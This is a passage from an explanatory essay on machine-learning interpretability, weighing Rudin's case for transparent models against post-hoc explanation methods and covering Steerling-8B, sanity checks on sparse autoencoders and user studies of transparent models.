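Rudin thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach to high-stakes decisions. Her main argument is about explanations that are themselves models imitating the original. If such an explanation always matched the original, people could use it instead. Otherwise, it is sometimes wrong. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a defendant cannot know whether their case is one of them. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

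Other explanations avoid this dilemma because they do not imitate the model, but they may contain too little information. In Rudin's example, an image classifier was given a photograph of a dog, and the map of the pixels that mattered for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map might think the classifier's answer was well founded.

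The dilemma does not rule out explanations that are accurate but incomplete. SBERT places "FC Barcelona" near Spanish politics, and knowing this does not make SBERT unnecessary. Even an explanation that is sometimes wrong can reveal a fault, because people can check the original model for it, as with the nail-fungus pattern in the diabetes model. Rudin accepts this in one case, where a neural network for X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She writes that even an explanation model would have exposed the problem. Her argument is much stronger against using explanations to certify that a model is sound, because a fault may lie in the tenth of cases that the explanation gets wrong.

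### Does ordinary training make explanations unreliable?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) accepts that methods for explaining a model after training can succeed, but argues that ordinary training does not guarantee it. Such training rewards only good predictions, so nothing makes the model's internals fit the assumptions of these methods. One method deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. If the training texts had no missing words, the change may be an arbitrary response to unfamiliar input rather than a measure of the word's importance. Linear probes can also mislead, because they can find a concept in a network's activations even if the network never uses it.

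Their alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns by filling in masked tokens, so a missing word is familiar input. Before the output, a concept layer splits the score of each possible token into an exact sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + an unexplained residual.

Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts to label the training text. They report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also state that their guarantee does not cover every neuron or attention head. The sum shows how much a concept contributed to a token's score, but explaining why the network activated that concept would still require a post-hoc method.

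### Do random autoencoders match trained ones?

As evidence against post-hoc methods, Madsen and colleagues cite a finding that random versions of sparse autoencoders match trained ones at detecting concepts and editing facts. It comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

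- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights are random and never change, although the thresholds for activity can.
- In the soft-frozen version, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

For the fact-editing test, the researchers copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French. All the measures in the table have a maximum of 1. The first row comes from a different type of autoencoder than the other two.

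| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The finding holds for detecting concepts, where completely random directions did as well as trained ones. With 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. But both frozen versions did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder at editing facts. Only the soft-frozen version matched it, and that version is not really random because it can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, and nearly all directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are roughly perpendicular to it.

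In a second, more worrying experiment, Korznikov and colleagues constructed artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in these vectors, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The true features of a real network are unknown, so a researcher could measure the explained variance but not the share of features recovered. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict against autoencoders, and they did not test transcoders.

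### Replies from the other side

Researchers can test an explanation by changing a component of the original model and measuring what happens, as Ameisen and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features. In their survey of built-in interpretability, Gao and colleagues accept that this partly answers the criticism of post-hoc methods, because the experiments act on the model itself rather than an approximation of it. They still object that the results are very fine-grained and hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

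Another reply, made in *No silver bullet*, is that transparent models need explanations too. The paper adds that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether a patient is over 50 and then whether they smoke, and predicts high risk for smokers of any age. The path for a 60-year-old smoker includes the age check, so a reader may wrongly think that age affected the prediction. A transparent model can therefore mislead a careless reader, but a careful reader can discover the mistake by looking at the other branch, which is impossible with an opaque model.

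### What people do with transparent models

Transparency helps only if people can use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports experiments that varied how many features a model had and whether participants could see how it worked. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made participants worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

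In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied models for public policy and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also found that transparent models were no easier to explain than opaque ones. They suggest that transparent models have their own weaknesses in explainability, and that more information about a model can confuse people.

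These results are a good reason to test a transparent model with its intended users before relying on those users to catch its errors. The results are less relevant to experts who examine a model before anyone uses it. A doctor can spend an afternoon checking the curves of a pneumonia model and find the misleading asthma effect, but someone judging one prediction after another has much less time.

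### Matching the choice to the case

If a transparent model predicts about as well as an opaque one, as in the FICO loan competition, there is little reason to keep the opaque one. The case for transparency is even stronger when people have to apply the model themselves. For children with blunt injuries to the torso, *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* considered only rules with fewer than ten steps, so that doctors could work through them in real time. Transparency may also justify some loss of accuracy when a hospital rations a treatment, because patients can see and challenge the rule. But for a diagnosis, most patients would probably prefer the more accurate model, even if it is opaque.

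Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good transparent model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods are at the same task. This requirement seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence needed to judge whether an opaque model is worth using.

Explaining the original model is necessary when the question is about a system that has already affected people. A defendant who wants to know whether COMPAS used race in his score needs evidence about COMPAS. The three-rule list that predicts rearrest about as well can't provide that evidence, though it may be a good reason for the court to stop using COMPAS.

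Explaining the original model is also the only option when no transparent model can do the job. Weight-sparse language models need far too much computing power to replace current chatbots, and Steerling-8B makes only part of its computation readable. Developers who want to understand a current chatbot therefore have to study the original. However, Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.
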